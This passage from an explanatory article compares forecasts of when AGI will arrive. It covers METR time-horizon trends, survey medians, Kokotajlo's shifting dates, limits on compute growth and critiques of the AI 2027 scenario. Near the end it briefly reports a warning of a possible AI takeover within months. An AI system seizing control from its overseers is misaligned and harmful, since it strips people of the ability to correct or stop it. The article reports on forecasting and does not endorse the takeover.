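The dates in the table run from 2027 to 2050, but much of that spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. A machine could surpass the best AI researchers and still be unable to assemble a model car. Lifland and colleagues could be right about 2027 and the AI Impacts respondents right about 2042 if AI took another 15 years to get from AI research to every task. But the AI Futures Project expects a shorter delay. According to 80,000 Hours, it expects one to three years between an automated coder and AI that beats experts at almost all cognitive tasks. So the two groups disagree mainly about what happens after AI takes over AI research.

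The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, and their median date of 2050 applies only if it does. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and an even chance only some years later. Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate their confidence.

Comparisons between forecasts are most reliable when different people answer the same question. The institute asked when AI would complete software tasks of at least eight hours with 80 per cent success on METR's test. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey and about three hours by September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Reaching eight hours from three takes 1.4 doublings, which would take about six months if each doubling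 takes four months, or about ten months at the older rate of seven. Either trend would reach eight hours during 2027, earlier than all three median forecasts.

The same groups had been more accurate about the near future. All three had expected the record to be between three and four hours at the end of 2026. It is odd that they predicted one doubling correctly but then allowed years for the next 1.4 doublings, unless they expected a slowdown.

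Growth in computing power for AI may slow. The 80,000 Hours article points out that it has been growing about threefold a year or more, but that ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, might be able to support just 20 per cent more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30 per cent a year, total computing power would grow about 1.56 times a year (1.2 × 1.3). A ninefold increase that used to take two years would then take almost five. The author therefore gives AGI a high chance of arriving while growth is fast and a lower chance each year after about 2032. On this view, if AGI doesn't arrive by about 2030, it may come much later.

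### How have the forecasts moved?

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. Estimates have not always moved in the same direction, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has published enough dates to show how much a well-informed person can change his mind.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
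|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so only neighbouring rows with the same milestone are strictly comparable. By the time *AI 2027* came out, its lead author's median date was no longer 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it "would be annoying". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. It assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

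Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They define an automated coder as an AI that a company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. They gave several reasons for expecting one sooner, including a faster trend in METR's time horizons. Another was Kokotajlo's own judgement. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80 per cent success, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

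By August the group wanted to rely less on that guess. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, but the dates hardly changed. Then METR published its findings on Anthropic. If AI caused 80 per cent of the rise to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They published their new dates on 10 November and warned that haste might have left errors in the modelling.

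Other measures lagged behind the scenario's predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, that period would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

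Naam thinks that even these figures overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff work with AI, where tasks are much messier than in METR's tests. The length of task that AI could handle with 80 per cent success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. His article uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published enough detail, while the November update depends heavily on METR's findings at Anthropic. The article and the update could each be accurate about the companies they describe. Until the same measurements exist for those companies, the choice between 2027 and a later date depends partly on whose data one trusts.

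Forecasters did reasonably well on short-term, well-defined questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The same forecasters' median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their record on one-year questions is mildly encouraging for that date, but it doesn't show whether benchmark scores lead to such AI.

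The company leaders' dates are too vague to show much change in their forecasts. Hassabis said "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 and "probably 3–5 years" a few months later. Amodei said two to three years in January 2025 and "a few years" at most in January 2026, which could mean the same date or a later one.

### Who has dated the later events?

Almost all these forecasts are only about when machines will match or beat people at some kind of work. Müller and Bostrom's respondents also expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence in less than 30 years. In the Cybernews poll, about 6 per cent thought superintelligence already existed and 13 per cent thought it was more than 25 years away.

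Forecasts about who will be in control are rarer. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano was warning of a possibility, and AI could take over without doing most of the world's thinking.

Kurzweil came closest to dating that event. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time. He reached the figure by extrapolating computing power, so any doubt about whether more computing power produces more ability also applies to the figure.

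None of the current forecasts in the table gives a date for minds near the limits of physics. If a superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, it will probably run on chips far from those limits.
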